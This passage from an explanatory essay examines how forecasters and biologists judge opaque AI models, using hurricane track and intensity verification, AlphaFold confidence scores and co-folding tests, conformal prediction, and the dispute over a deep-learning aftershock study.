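For 48-hour track forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season, the baseline's average error was 191.0 nautical miles and NHC's was 49.2, so NHC's skill was 100 × (191.0 − 49.2)/191.0, or 74%. DeepMind's average error was 41.4 nautical miles, for a skill of 78%. The main US physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), had an average error of 78.9 nautical miles and a skill of 59%.

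Forecast error and skill can rise together, because skill measures how much smaller the error is than a baseline's. NHC's five-day intensity error in the Atlantic was 20.4 knots in 2025, up from an average of 13.6 over the previous five years. The baseline's error rose more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, because so many storms strengthened quickly, so NHC's skill rose from 32% to 46%.

Comparisons also have to be fair to every model. If one model missed the season's hardest storm because its computer was down, its average would look too good. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season*, compare models only on identical sets of forecasts, and they leave out any model that was unavailable more than a third of the time. When a model's run finishes too late for the forecaster to use, they take an earlier run and shift it to match the storm's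 current position. Their average errors for the Atlantic in 2025 were:

| Hours ahead | Track, NHC (nautical miles) | Track, DeepMind | Track, baseline | Intensity, NHC (knots) | Intensity, DeepMind | Intensity, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 41.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 88.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 13.7 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 141.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 18.9 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 191.0 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 22.9 |
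| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 241.9 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 293.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 31.0 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 377.2 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 35.0 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 428.8 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 37.3 |

### Whether the model beat the forecasters

For Atlantic tracks in 2025, DeepMind's model had a smaller error than NHC's official forecast at every lead time except 120 hours. This supports Local 10's report that the model beat the official forecast across nearly every forecast period. Hogsett, however, says in the National Weather Service interview that the official forecast is "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly" outperformed NHC from 12 to 72 hours, which seems too modest because its error at 72 hours was 18% smaller. In the eastern Pacific, the model had the smaller track error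 at every lead time from 36 hours on, and the gap reached 27% at 96 hours.

NHC's figures don't support Local 10's report that DeepMind was also more accurate than NHC on intensity across most forecast periods. In the Atlantic, DeepMind was more accurate at only three of the eight lead times, by less than one knot each time, and the two tied at 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, NHC was more accurate at all eight.

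Hogsett's statement is easier to defend over a longer period. From 2023 to 2025, NHC's Atlantic track forecasts were about 5% more skillful than those of the best individual model in the comparison, ECMWF's physics-based model. The comparison excludes DeepMind's model, which is too new. For 2025 tracks, though, his statement is wrong, and NHC had already acknowledged in its preview that a few experimental models had lower errors than its own forecasts at some lead times.

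NHC's forecasters had access to DeepMind's forecasts while writing their own, so copying them might have reduced NHC's track errors. One reason not to is that forecasters also want each forecast to agree reasonably well with the last. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, explains that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this, because an official planning an evacuation can't easily use a forecast that jumps back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much lower than NHC's, but its early forecasts jumped around far more.

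In 2025 NHC's forecasters also scored higher than every model they had in real time, including DeepMind's, at predicting rapid intensification in the Atlantic. A storm intensifies rapidly when its maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. NHC scores these forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms.

One season is a smaller test than it looks from the number of forecasts, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same mistake. The Atlantic comparison contains 193 forecasts at 12 hours but only 59 at 120 hours, and those 59 come from at most eleven named storms because DeepMind's model was not available for the first two. The GFS wrongly predicted that Melissa would turn away before reaching Jamaica, and Local 10 reports that Melissa alone raised the GFS's average Atlantic error at four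 to seven days by roughly 20 to 30%.

Results from a second season therefore matter a lot, and Lowry reports figures through 6 September 2026 from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track forecasts were again more accurate than NHC's, by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

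These figures end before some of the year's most important storms. Isaias, the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, struck Florida on 9 October, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). Polo, the eastern Pacific's strongest storm of the year, formed on 20 September. The Atlantic had ten named storms and the eastern Pacific twenty, so the season's results will reflect Pacific storms more than the ones that threaten Florida. NHC published its reports on the previous two seasons in the following March and April, so a full verification of 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027.

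### Good on tracks, useless on winds

A model that forecasts one quantity well may forecast another badly. In 2025, ECMWF's learned model predicted hurricane tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model did, but Local 10 reports that the learned model's intensity forecasts had basically no skill. Anyone who trusted its wind forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have expected much weaker hurricanes than the ones that arrived.

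Local 10 attributes much of the failure to training data too coarse to capture a hurricane's core, and to training that rewards a small average error. If a hurricane is equally likely to hit either of two islands, with winds of 100 knots on the island it hits and 20 on the other, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 60 knots on both. That is below the 64-knot minimum for a hurricane, so the forecast shows no hurricane on either island. DeepMind's developers avoided the problem by adding the recorded intensities of past hurricanes to the training data.

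NHC detected this fault through verification alone, without an explanation of the model, although knowing how ECMWF had trained the model helped explain the fault. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. Lowry notes that the correction applies only to the single forecast so far, and warns forecasters to expect the ensemble to underestimate hurricane strength.

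### Whether the spread can be trusted

The forecast cone is NHC's best-known picture of uncertainty. To make it, NHC draws a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain two-thirds of NHC's forecast errors from the previous five years. In 2026 the Atlantic circles have a radius of 62 nautical miles at 48 hours and 200 at 120 hours. They are the same size for every storm, whether its path is easy or hard to predict.

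An ensemble can indicate how uncertain today's forecast is. At one point DeepMind's runs for Melissa agreed on a turn but disagreed about how fast the storm would move. Four days ahead, some still had it over Jamaica and others had it northeast of Cuba. Such a range is useful only if it is about the right width. If the real storm behaves like one more run from the same ensemble, and M runs scatter around their average with variance σ², then the expected squared error of the average is

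σ² + σ²/M = σ²(1 + 1/M).

With 50 runs, the factor in brackets is 1.02, so over many forecasts the typical error of the average should be almost the same size as the typical scatter of the runs. If the runs typically scatter by 60 nautical miles, the ensemble understates the uncertainty when their average typically misses by 90 and overstates it when the average misses by only 40.

One storm can't show whether 48 runs out of 50 should be read as a 96% chance that Melissa's winds would reach 140 knots. NHC does check the calibration of the probabilities its own staff assign to a patch of disturbed weather becoming a tropical cyclone. In 2025 their two-day probabilities for the Atlantic were generally well calibrated, while their seven-day probabilities of 10 to 30% were too low.

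NHC's comparison of average errors can't show whether DeepMind's ensemble has the right spread. Local 10 reports an analysis by Mark DeMaria that gives some evidence. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but did poorly at shorter lead times. Google changed part of the system in September 2025, which may have affected the result.

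Runs can also agree because they share a fault. If ECMWF's AI ensemble makes hurricanes too weak, all 51 runs may wrongly predict a weak storm. Google raised the maximum size of its ensemble from 50 runs to 1,000 for 2026. The extra runs might reveal dangerous outcomes that are unlikely, but they would not remove a bias that all the runs share.

### What forecasters want to know first

Forecasters take time to trust a new AI tool, even one with a good score. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) concluded that forecasters come to judge a tool trustworthy gradually, through using it. They interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each about one of two new AI tools, which predicted either the chance of severe hail or the form a thunderstorm would take. They asked how the type of model, its training, its inputs,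 its performance, its developers and the chance to try out its output affected the forecasters' view of it.

McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* combines these interviews with 13 others about coastal fog and describes three overlapping phases. Forecasters first find out what the tool is, then look into it further while it has no effect on their work, and finally watch it in real time and perhaps use it. Some worried that the tools would miss extreme events because the training data contained so few, or that colleagues would use a tool outside the conditions it was built for. Some thought a black box might put colleagues off. Others cared little about how developers had built a tool, as long as it verified well and helped them do their job.

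The interviews took place between October 2021 and July 2023 and did not concern hurricanes, but the phases closely resemble what NHC did in 2024 and 2025. They suggest that forecasters want some information about a model but don't need a full explanation of it. Forecasters can use a model's training data and inputs to see where it is likely to fail, which a short test record may not show.

Experience with a model can mislead people too. In a 2024 experiment that McGovern describes, forecasters and researchers rated week-ahead forecasts from the GFS and three AI models. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days, more often than it had the best objective scores. McGovern suggests they preferred its more realistic detail. A forecaster who relied only on her impressions might therefore keep a less accurate model because its maps looked more realistic, so she also needs the scores.

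### One source among several

Franklin's analysis found that DeepMind's model had the most accurate track and intensity forecasts of any model in 2025. Yet he told Freedman, in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that it is in some ways harder to use than the older models because it is "kind of a black box". He said it isn't tied to physics and can produce any answer it finds in past data. When a physics-based model predicts a strange turn, a forecaster can check whether the pressure system steering the storm in the model is really there. With a learned model, she has less evidence for judging whether a surprising forecast is right.

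NHC reduces this problem by treating the model as one source among several. Hogsett points out that learned and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, which makes a second forecast valuable even if nobody can explain it. If two forecasts each typically miss by 60 nautical miles and their errors are unrelated, their average typically misses by 60/√2, or about 42. Averaging gains nothing if both forecasts always make the same error. The benefit therefore depends on how their errors are related, which forecasters can measure from past storms without looking inside either model.

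Hogsett nevertheless says one disadvantage of AI models is that it is hard to know why they gave a particular answer, and that researchers are working on this. NHC began using the model before that work was finished. It decided for itself when its forecasters could use the model and how much weight to give it, and Hogsett mentions no particular score that a model had to reach. NHC must also meet accuracy goals of its own under a 1993 federal law on government performance. For 48-hour Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the goals were average errors of 52 nautical miles and 10 knots. It missed both, with average errors of 53.4 nautical miles and 13.7 knots.

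NHC could use a threshold like this because it gets feedback quickly. It issues a forecast every six hours, learns within five days how good it was, and can score every model on the same storms. NHC lost little by testing first, because the older models kept running and its forecasts were already good. In the earlier calculation of whether to act or study first, the delay D was therefore small, and the study was mostly more validation.

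The feedback is much weaker for the rarest storms. A low average error over a season is little evidence that a model can forecast a hurricane stronger than any in its training data. Researchers have to test for that separately, along with whether the model's forecasts are consistent with known physics. If a learned model fails on such a storm, NHC's forecasters will still have the physics-based models to compare it with, as long as NOAA and ECMWF keep running them.

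## Protein structures used with confidence scores

A hurricane forecaster learns within five days how good a forecast was, but a biologist who relies on a predicted protein structure may never find out, because determining the real structure can take months or years of laboratory work. Biologists still adopted AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting these structures, although it did not explain how proteins fold. It had done very well in blind tests, and each prediction came with an estimate of how wrong each part might be.

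### A final shape, with no account of the folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are linked. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Each residue contributes a short piece of the chain's backbone and a side chain that sticks out from it. Drugs mostly work by fitting into a pocket lined with side chains, so a drug designer needs to know the positions of the side chains as well as the backbone.

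*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version of AlphaFold. At the time, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Simulating the physical forces on a protein chain had proved too demanding even for medium-sized proteins. AlphaFold instead relies heavily on evolution. It finds related proteins from other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often has to be balanced by a change in the other. A neural network trained on known structures turns these patterns into positions for the atoms.

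Jumper and colleagues examined part of how the network reaches its predictions by reading off the structure it had produced after each of its 48 main processing blocks. For one protein the right shape appeared early, while for another the shape changed several times and needed nearly all the blocks. This partly explains the model, but it doesn't show how a real chain folds in a cell, and it gives a biologist little reason to believe one prediction over another. Someone who wants to know whether a drug could fit into a pocket doesn't need to understand the folding process, as long as she knows how far off the final shape might be.

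### Blind tests every two years

The best evidence about accuracy comes from CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, laboratories send newly determined structures to the organizers before publishing them. The organizers release only the sequences, teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the real structures, which no team can have used to train its model.

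In the 2020 round of CASP, AlphaFold's backbone positions had a median error of 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. CASP had been measuring progress for 26 years by then, so biologists didn't have to rely on DeepMind's own account of the improvement.

By the 2024 round, predictions for single proteins had almost stopped improving. In their review of the round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think this is because most predictions already agree with experiment about as well as experimental uncertainty allows. An assessor even used computed models to suggest improvements to three experimental structures.

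Other kinds of prediction were less successful. Predictions of how several proteins fit together were good but probably short of experimental accuracy, and they were poor for three of the eight targets in which an antibody or a similar molecule binds to another protein. For RNA, neural networks did no better than older methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known. AlphaFold3, the 2024 version, can also place drug-like molecules on proteins, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider that good enough for a chemist choosing the next compound to make, so roughly half of its placements were adequate. The proteins in this test were well-studied drug targets, and some had similar complexes already in the public archive.

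*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold3 beat AlphaFold2 on easier targets in the official ranking, but not on harder ones. AlphaFold3 was slightly better for complexes of several proteins, but the advantage disappeared when teams used AlphaFold2 to generate a very large number of candidate structures.

### One score for each residue, another for each pair

CASP results are averages over many proteins, but a biologist usually has a question about one protein. AlphaFold therefore gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". The local distance difference test compares a prediction with a known structure.

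Suppose 20 atoms lie close to a residue in the real structure. The prediction gets 10 of their distances from the residue right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The residue's score is the average of 50, 70, 90 and 100%, which is 77.5. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes how AlphaFold learns to estimate this score. During training the real structures are available, so a small extra part of the network learns to predict the score from the main network's internal numbers for that residue. A new protein has no known structure to compare with the prediction, so the biologist gets only the estimate.

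A pLDDT of 90 therefore means the network predicts that about 90% of the distances between the residue and its neighbors are right, averaged over the four tolerances. It doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place.

DeepMind divides the scale into four bands. The decisions that each one supports depend on how much error the user can tolerate:

- **Above 90 (very high):** The backbone is usually accurate, and about 80% of side chains leave it in the right direction. This is enough to choose a residue to alter in an experiment. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) did something similar in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. In a confident prediction for an enzyme that helps maintain blood sugar, they noticed a residue that might control access to the active site. They presented this as a hypothesis for experiments to confirm.
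- **70 to 90 (high):** The backbone is generally right, but side chains may not be. A biologist can compare the protein's overall shape with that of distant relatives, but she shouldn't work out from it exactly where a drug touches the protein.
- **50 to 70 (low):** The structure may suggest what to investigate, but its details need other evidence.
- **Below 50 (very low):** The positions are not worth using. The low score itself may still be informative, because many such regions have no fixed shape. Used as a test for these regions, pLDDT had an AUROC of 0.897.

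In human proteins, 36% of residues have confidence scores above 90, and 58% have scores above 70. Many of the rest probably belong to regions without a fixed shape, so experiments could not determine one either.

pLDDT concerns only a residue's surroundings, so AlphaFold also provides the predicted aligned error (PAE) for every pair of residues. The University of Virginia's *Confidence Metrics* defines PAE as the expected error in the position of residue X when the predicted and true structures are lined up on residue Y. The network computes PAE from its internal table of residue pairs.

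If a protein has two compact parts, called domains, joined by a flexible link, every residue in both domains could have a pLDDT of 95 even though the predicted angle between the domains is little more than a guess. The PAE might be 2 Å for two residues in the same domain and 20 Å for residues in different ones. A biologist who looked only at pLDDT could mistake the gap between the domains for a drug pocket. Goddard (2022), in *AlphaFold Error Estimates*, recommends using PAE to judge the placement of domains and pLDDT to judge a residue's local environment.

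### One in ten of the most confident residues

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data to find out how far to trust the scores. X-ray experiments on a protein crystal produce a density map, which shows where the protein's electrons are. The team used 102 good maps made without using the published structures, so the maps weren't biased toward those structures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, while AlphaFold's predictions averaged 0.56. This suggests that when a prediction and a published structure disagreed, the prediction was usually wrong.

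The team also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the published structure:

| pLDDT | Median error (Å) | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

About 10% of the most confident residues were therefore off by more than 2 Å. The last row suggests that part of this is real flexibility, since two experiments on the same protein also differ by that much for 5% of residues. Another part comes from a mismatch between the test and the score. The team laid each whole prediction over the real structure, so all the residues in a domain at the wrong angle counted as errors, even if they were placed correctly relative to their neighbours. Bending the predictions to remove such large-scale distortions reduced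 the median difference over a whole chain from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. PAE is the score that should indicate this kind of error.

AlphaFold can get a side chain wrong even when the backbone is right. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of predicted side chains differed clearly from the published structure, and 7% were incompatible with the density map. AlphaFold did no better on the residues biologists care about most. Of the 733 residues that the original papers discussed by name, 7% were also incompatible with the map.

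With an error rate of 10% per residue, a pocket lined by 11 residues has about a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of having all of them within 2 Å, if the errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster, so the real chance is probably higher, but a designer still shouldn't treat a pocket predicted with very high confidence as a measured one.

The scores are still useful. Jumper and colleagues compared average pLDDT with true accuracy for 10,795 chains and found a correlation of 0.76. The scores did not generally overstate or understate accuracy. In the 2024 CASP, teams had to pick the best of about 8,040 models for each protein. Choosing by AlphaFold2's own scores produced picks that fell short of the best model by a median of only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods.

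Crystallographers can use imperfect predictions safely because their data will expose many of the errors. An X-ray experiment loses part of the information needed to compute a density map, and a rough model of the protein can supply it. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that both major software packages for this work now convert pLDDT into an estimate of error when they import a prediction. The crystallographer then corrects the model wherever it doesn't fit the measurements, which a drug designer who has only the prediction cannot do.

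### Drug molecules in ruined pockets

The newest models predict a protein's shape and the position of a small molecule on it together, which is called co-folding. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 Å of the right position without being told where the binding pocket was, compared with 38% for the previous best method. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether such models had learned the chemistry that holds a molecule in place. They altered binding pockets so that the molecule should no longer fit, and checked whether the predictions changed. This is a physical consistency check, which tests whether a model responds to a change as known theory predicts. Researchers run similar checks on weather models.

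They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven residues hold the ATP in place, some of them by attracting its negative charge. The team changed all eleven in three ways:

- They replaced each with glycine, the smallest residue, which removes the side chains that held the ATP.
- They replaced each with phenylalanine, a bulky, oily residue that fills the pocket.
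- They replaced each with a residue of very different size and polarity.

They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four models left the ATP in essentially the same place. With phenylalanine, some moved it, but two kept it entirely inside the filled pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test on MEK1, which was not. Three of the four models placed the drug molecule correctly in the unaltered MEK1, and those three barely moved it after any of the changes.

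AlphaFold3 was then run on 285 known complexes. Among those with a confidence score above 80, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the intact pockets. After the pockets were altered, it still put the molecule in the original position in 42 to 52% of cases, depending on the change. So more than half of the correct placements stayed the same even when the pocket that should have explained them was destroyed. This share hardly depended on the confidence score, so a user could not have screened out these predictions by requiring a higher score.

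The glycine test is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. When Masters and colleagues simulated the physics of the altered CDK2 pockets, ATP was bound 42% of the time in the glycine version, compared with 61% in the original, so it was not unreasonable for the models to leave it there. ATP was never bound in the other two altered versions, so the evidence against the models comes from their predictions for those.

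Masters and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the protein and altering the molecule. In one series they added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the bonds that hold it in the pocket. Boltz-1 kept even the fully altered sugar close to the pocket. Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first addition, which Masters and colleagues count as the correct response. In their own simulation, however, the sugar was still bound 81% of the time after the first addition and dropped to 6% only after the second. So even when a model moves the molecule, that doesn't prove it has the chemistry right.

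Masters and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the failures. The models rely on related sequences and similar known structures, and a protein with 11 changed residues out of hundreds still matches nearly the same relatives as the original. The models may in effect be applying a rule that proteins in this family bind ATP at this site. That rule works well for natural proteins but fails when the pocket no longer resembles the family's.

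The test doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because nobody designs drugs for a protein with 11 ruined residues. It does show that a model can give a high score without having found a chemical reason for the molecule to be there. That matters most for new proteins and new kinds of drugs, where similarity to known examples is a poor guide. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which the accuracy of co-folding models fell dramatically on unfamiliar complexes. Masters and colleagues recommend checking a placement before relying on it for an important decision, by looking for overlapping atoms, repeating the prediction with small changes, and then running a physics simulation or an experiment.

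### From a score to a guaranteed error rate

A confidence score would be more useful if it came with a known error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can provide one for any model, however opaque, using cases with known answers.

Suppose a laboratory uses a model that places drug molecules and states an expected error in ångströms for each placement. The laboratory wants a margin around each new placement that will be too small only 10% of the time. It would proceed as follows:

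1. Collect 99 complexes whose structures are known and which the model has not seen in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, divide the actual error by the expected error. A ratio of 2 means that the placement was twice as far off as the model expected.
3. Sort the 99 ratios from smallest to largest.
4. Find the cut-off, which is the ratio in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here n is the number of calibration cases, α is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, the cut-off is the 90th smallest ratio.
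5. Multiply the expected error of each new placement by the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1.8 and the model expects an error of 1 Å, the margin is 1.8 Å.

If the new complex is the same sort of case as the other 99, its unknown ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the ratios are ranked from smallest to largest. The margin is large enough if the ratio is in one of the first 90 positions, which has a 90% chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general proof.

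This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, and it holds even if the expected errors are poor. A poor model gets a large cut-off, and its margins may be too wide to be useful. With only eight calibration cases, the formula requires the ninth smallest ratio, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin can have a 10% guarantee.

The argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change the probabilities. *Robust Validation* (2020) warns that the guarantee can fail even if only the mix of inputs changes, and that when it does hold, it holds only on average. For example, suppose 90% of a laboratory's proteins are familiar and their margins are large enough 95% of the time. The margins for the other 10% could be large enough only 45% of the time, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

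### Searching for the function of unknown genes

*Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* (Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a common task in biology, guessing what an unknown protein does by searching a database for similar proteins whose function is known. Protein-Vec, a neural network for such searches, gives nearly every pair of proteins a similarity score between 0.9995 and 1, so biologists can't tell from the scores which matches are worth testing in an experiment.

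Boger and colleagues used a variant of the method above to limit false matches. They used proteins with known families to find the score above which no more than 10% of the returned matches should be false. They then searched for matches to genes of unknown function in a bacterium that researchers had stripped down to the genes it needs to live. Nearly 20% of its protein-coding genes had no known function when its makers published it, and 39.6% of these now had a match that passed the cut-off. Because the cut-off is strict, the search found only about a quarter of the true matches in tests.

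A calibrated cut-off also lets a search return no match. When the team gave part of a coronavirus antibody to a model that classifies enzymes, the model's usual selection rules assigned it to enzyme classes, although an antibody is not an enzyme. With the conformal cut-off, the model assigned it to none.

Boger and colleagues checked whether their data were exchangeable. They compared proteins added to the database in the second half of 2022 with those added in the following six months, and the errors had nearly the same distribution. But all of these proteins came from families that were already identified. Standard searches had found no known relatives for the bacterium's mysterious genes, so these genes may well be harder cases, and the actual share of false matches among them could exceed 10%.

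In another experiment, they chose a cut-off that should miss only 1% of related proteins in one database, then used it to filter a much larger collection of AlphaFold structures before a slower, more detailed comparison. On this new task, the cut-off missed about 18% of the strongest matches on average. They had not expected the guarantee to carry over exactly, and suggest calibrating on the detailed comparison itself.

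This remedy may not be available for truly novel proteins. Biologists have studied some organisms far more than others and have sequenced only a fraction of life, so whole protein families are missing from the databases. Boger and colleagues point to newer methods that adjust for some differences between old and new cases, but nobody can calibrate on an undiscovered family. If a search matches a protein from such a family to a known one, the biologist must still test the match in the laboratory, and the score mainly helps her decide which protein to test first.

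## Aftershock prediction and the limits of a test score

Most scientists who train a model have no outside test like those that hurricane and protein models faced, so they test it on their own data that they held back from training. A dispute about earthquake aftershocks shows how little a good score on such a test can mean.

### A better score than the standard theory

Thousands of aftershocks can follow a large earthquake, or mainshock. Seismologists can predict fairly well how quickly they die away, but predicting where they will occur is harder. The best-known physical theory is that the mainshock changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and that aftershocks occur where the change brings other faults closer to slipping. Seismologists calculate this as the change in Coulomb stress,

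ΔCFS = Δτ + μ·Δσ,

where Δτ is the change in the stress pushing the two sides of a fault past each other, Δσ is the change in the stress pulling them apart, and μ is a friction coefficient. Where the result is negative, in a "stress shadow", there should be fewer aftershocks.

DeVries, Viégas and colleagues proposed a much-publicized alternative in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, published in *Nature* in August 2018. They used 199 reconstructions of how faults slipped in 118 mainshocks. They divided the rock around each rupture into cubes 5 km across and labeled each cube by whether it contained an aftershock within a year. They trained a neural network on about 75% of the mainshocks, with more than 131,000 aftershocks, and tested it on the rest, with more than 30,000. For each cube, the network received 12 numbers: the absolute values of the six components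 of the stress change, and the negatives of those values. The network had six layers of 50 units and 13,451 adjustable parameters.

The network's AUROC on the test earthquakes was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress. But only 6% of the cubes to which it gave an output above 0.5 contained an aftershock. DeVries and colleagues left out many of the empty cubes during training, which made the outputs far too high as probabilities, and AUROC doesn't measure that kind of error.

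They then tried to explain the network by running it on an idealized earthquake and comparing the resulting map with 40 simple measures. Three measures of the size of the stress change, including the maximum change in shear stress, each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the map. DeVries and colleagues concluded that the network had identified physical quantities that may control how earthquakes trigger others. *Nature* ran a news headline saying that AI "nails" aftershock predictions, but DeVries told AFP, in *OK computer* (2018), that the work was "a motivating beginning, rather than an ending".

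### Two parameters instead of 13,451

In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) replaced the network with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a number between 0 and 1. Their first version had two parameters and one input, the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. Its AUROC on the same test was 0.85. They also pointed out that DeVries and her co-authors had published similar scores for such measures in 2017, before trying a deep network.

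Their second version used no stress at all. Its inputs were a cube's distance from the rupture, r, and the average slip on the fault, d, both in meters:

output = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 10.18 − 2.32·log₁₀ r + 1.16·log₁₀ d.

If the fault slipped 1 m, the model outputs 0.71 for a cube 10 km away and 0.19 for one 100 km away. These numbers are also too high as probabilities, but they rank the cubes slightly better than the network did, with an AUROC of 0.86. The model has three parameters and is consistent with what seismologists already knew, that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture.

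*Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) explains why a deep network could add so little. Deep networks do best when they have to find patterns across many raw inputs, such as the 784 pixels in even a small image of a handwritten digit. This network's input was a table with each cube as a separate row of 12 numbers, rather than a map of the earthquake.

### What the match implies about the physics

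Brendan Meade, the senior author of the 2018 paper, replied in *Nature* that the match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". One of the paper's figures supports him, giving the maximum change in shear stress an AUROC of about 0.847, almost the same as the network's. In a variant that left out the deepest cubes, this measure did slightly better than the network, with 0.838 against 0.833. But the abstract compares the network only with Coulomb stress, so the gain of 0.27 appears to come from deep learning, although nearly all of it came from replacing one simple formula with another.

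The distance model is a bigger problem for the claim to physical insight. If distance and slip rank the cubes as well as stress does, the test can't show that shear stress controls where aftershocks occur. Stress changes get smaller with distance, so a measure of their size will score well whether or not stress is the cause.

In their review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo argue that the choice of inputs made this outcome inevitable. Without the signs of the stress changes, the network could not tell an increase in stress from an equal decrease, and the inputs mostly reflected distance from the fault. DeVries and colleagues had noted that their network's map did not fit the idea of stress shadows next to the fault, but this is weak evidence against stress shadows because the inputs lacked those signs.

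The explanation of the model may well have been correct, since the three stress measures reproduced the network's map better than distance did. The inference from the model to aftershocks themselves failed, and Sullivan would want separate evidence for it. Shear stress and Coulomb stress may still matter. Mignan suggests that Coulomb stress scored badly because of how DeVries and colleagues calculated it. He thinks its AUROC might also have been about 0.85 if they had assumed that the mainshock relieved all the stress in the region, but he calls this speculation.

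### The complaint about overlapping data

The data scientist Rajiv Shah raised a separate objection in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019). He reports that he reran the published code and found a much higher AUROC on the test data than on the training data, when models normally do better on data they have already seen. He suspected data leakage, where information unavailable in real use enters a model's training or testing and inflates its score. He also got similar results with only 1,500 of the 4.7 million rows of data.

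Shah sent his findings to *Nature*, which told him in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction because DeVries and colleagues were mainly interested in insight into the natural world, not in "details of the algorithm design". According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), DeVries and Meade told the journal that his concerns had no scientific foundation. They wrote that their goal had been insight into aftershock patterns, and added, "We accomplished this goal." *Nature*'s reason is poor, because an insight that rests on a model's test score is unreliable if the test is flawed. The journal did publish Mignan and Broccardo's criticism in October 2019, with Meade's reply, but that exchange was about the simpler model.

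Neither response settles whether the training and test data overlapped. DeVries and colleagues split the data by mainshock, so no mainshock could be in both sets. But two large earthquakes close together in place and time could share aftershocks, and a random split could put one earthquake in each set. The summary of Shah's code, *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, mentions only "potential leakage" in how the sets were made.

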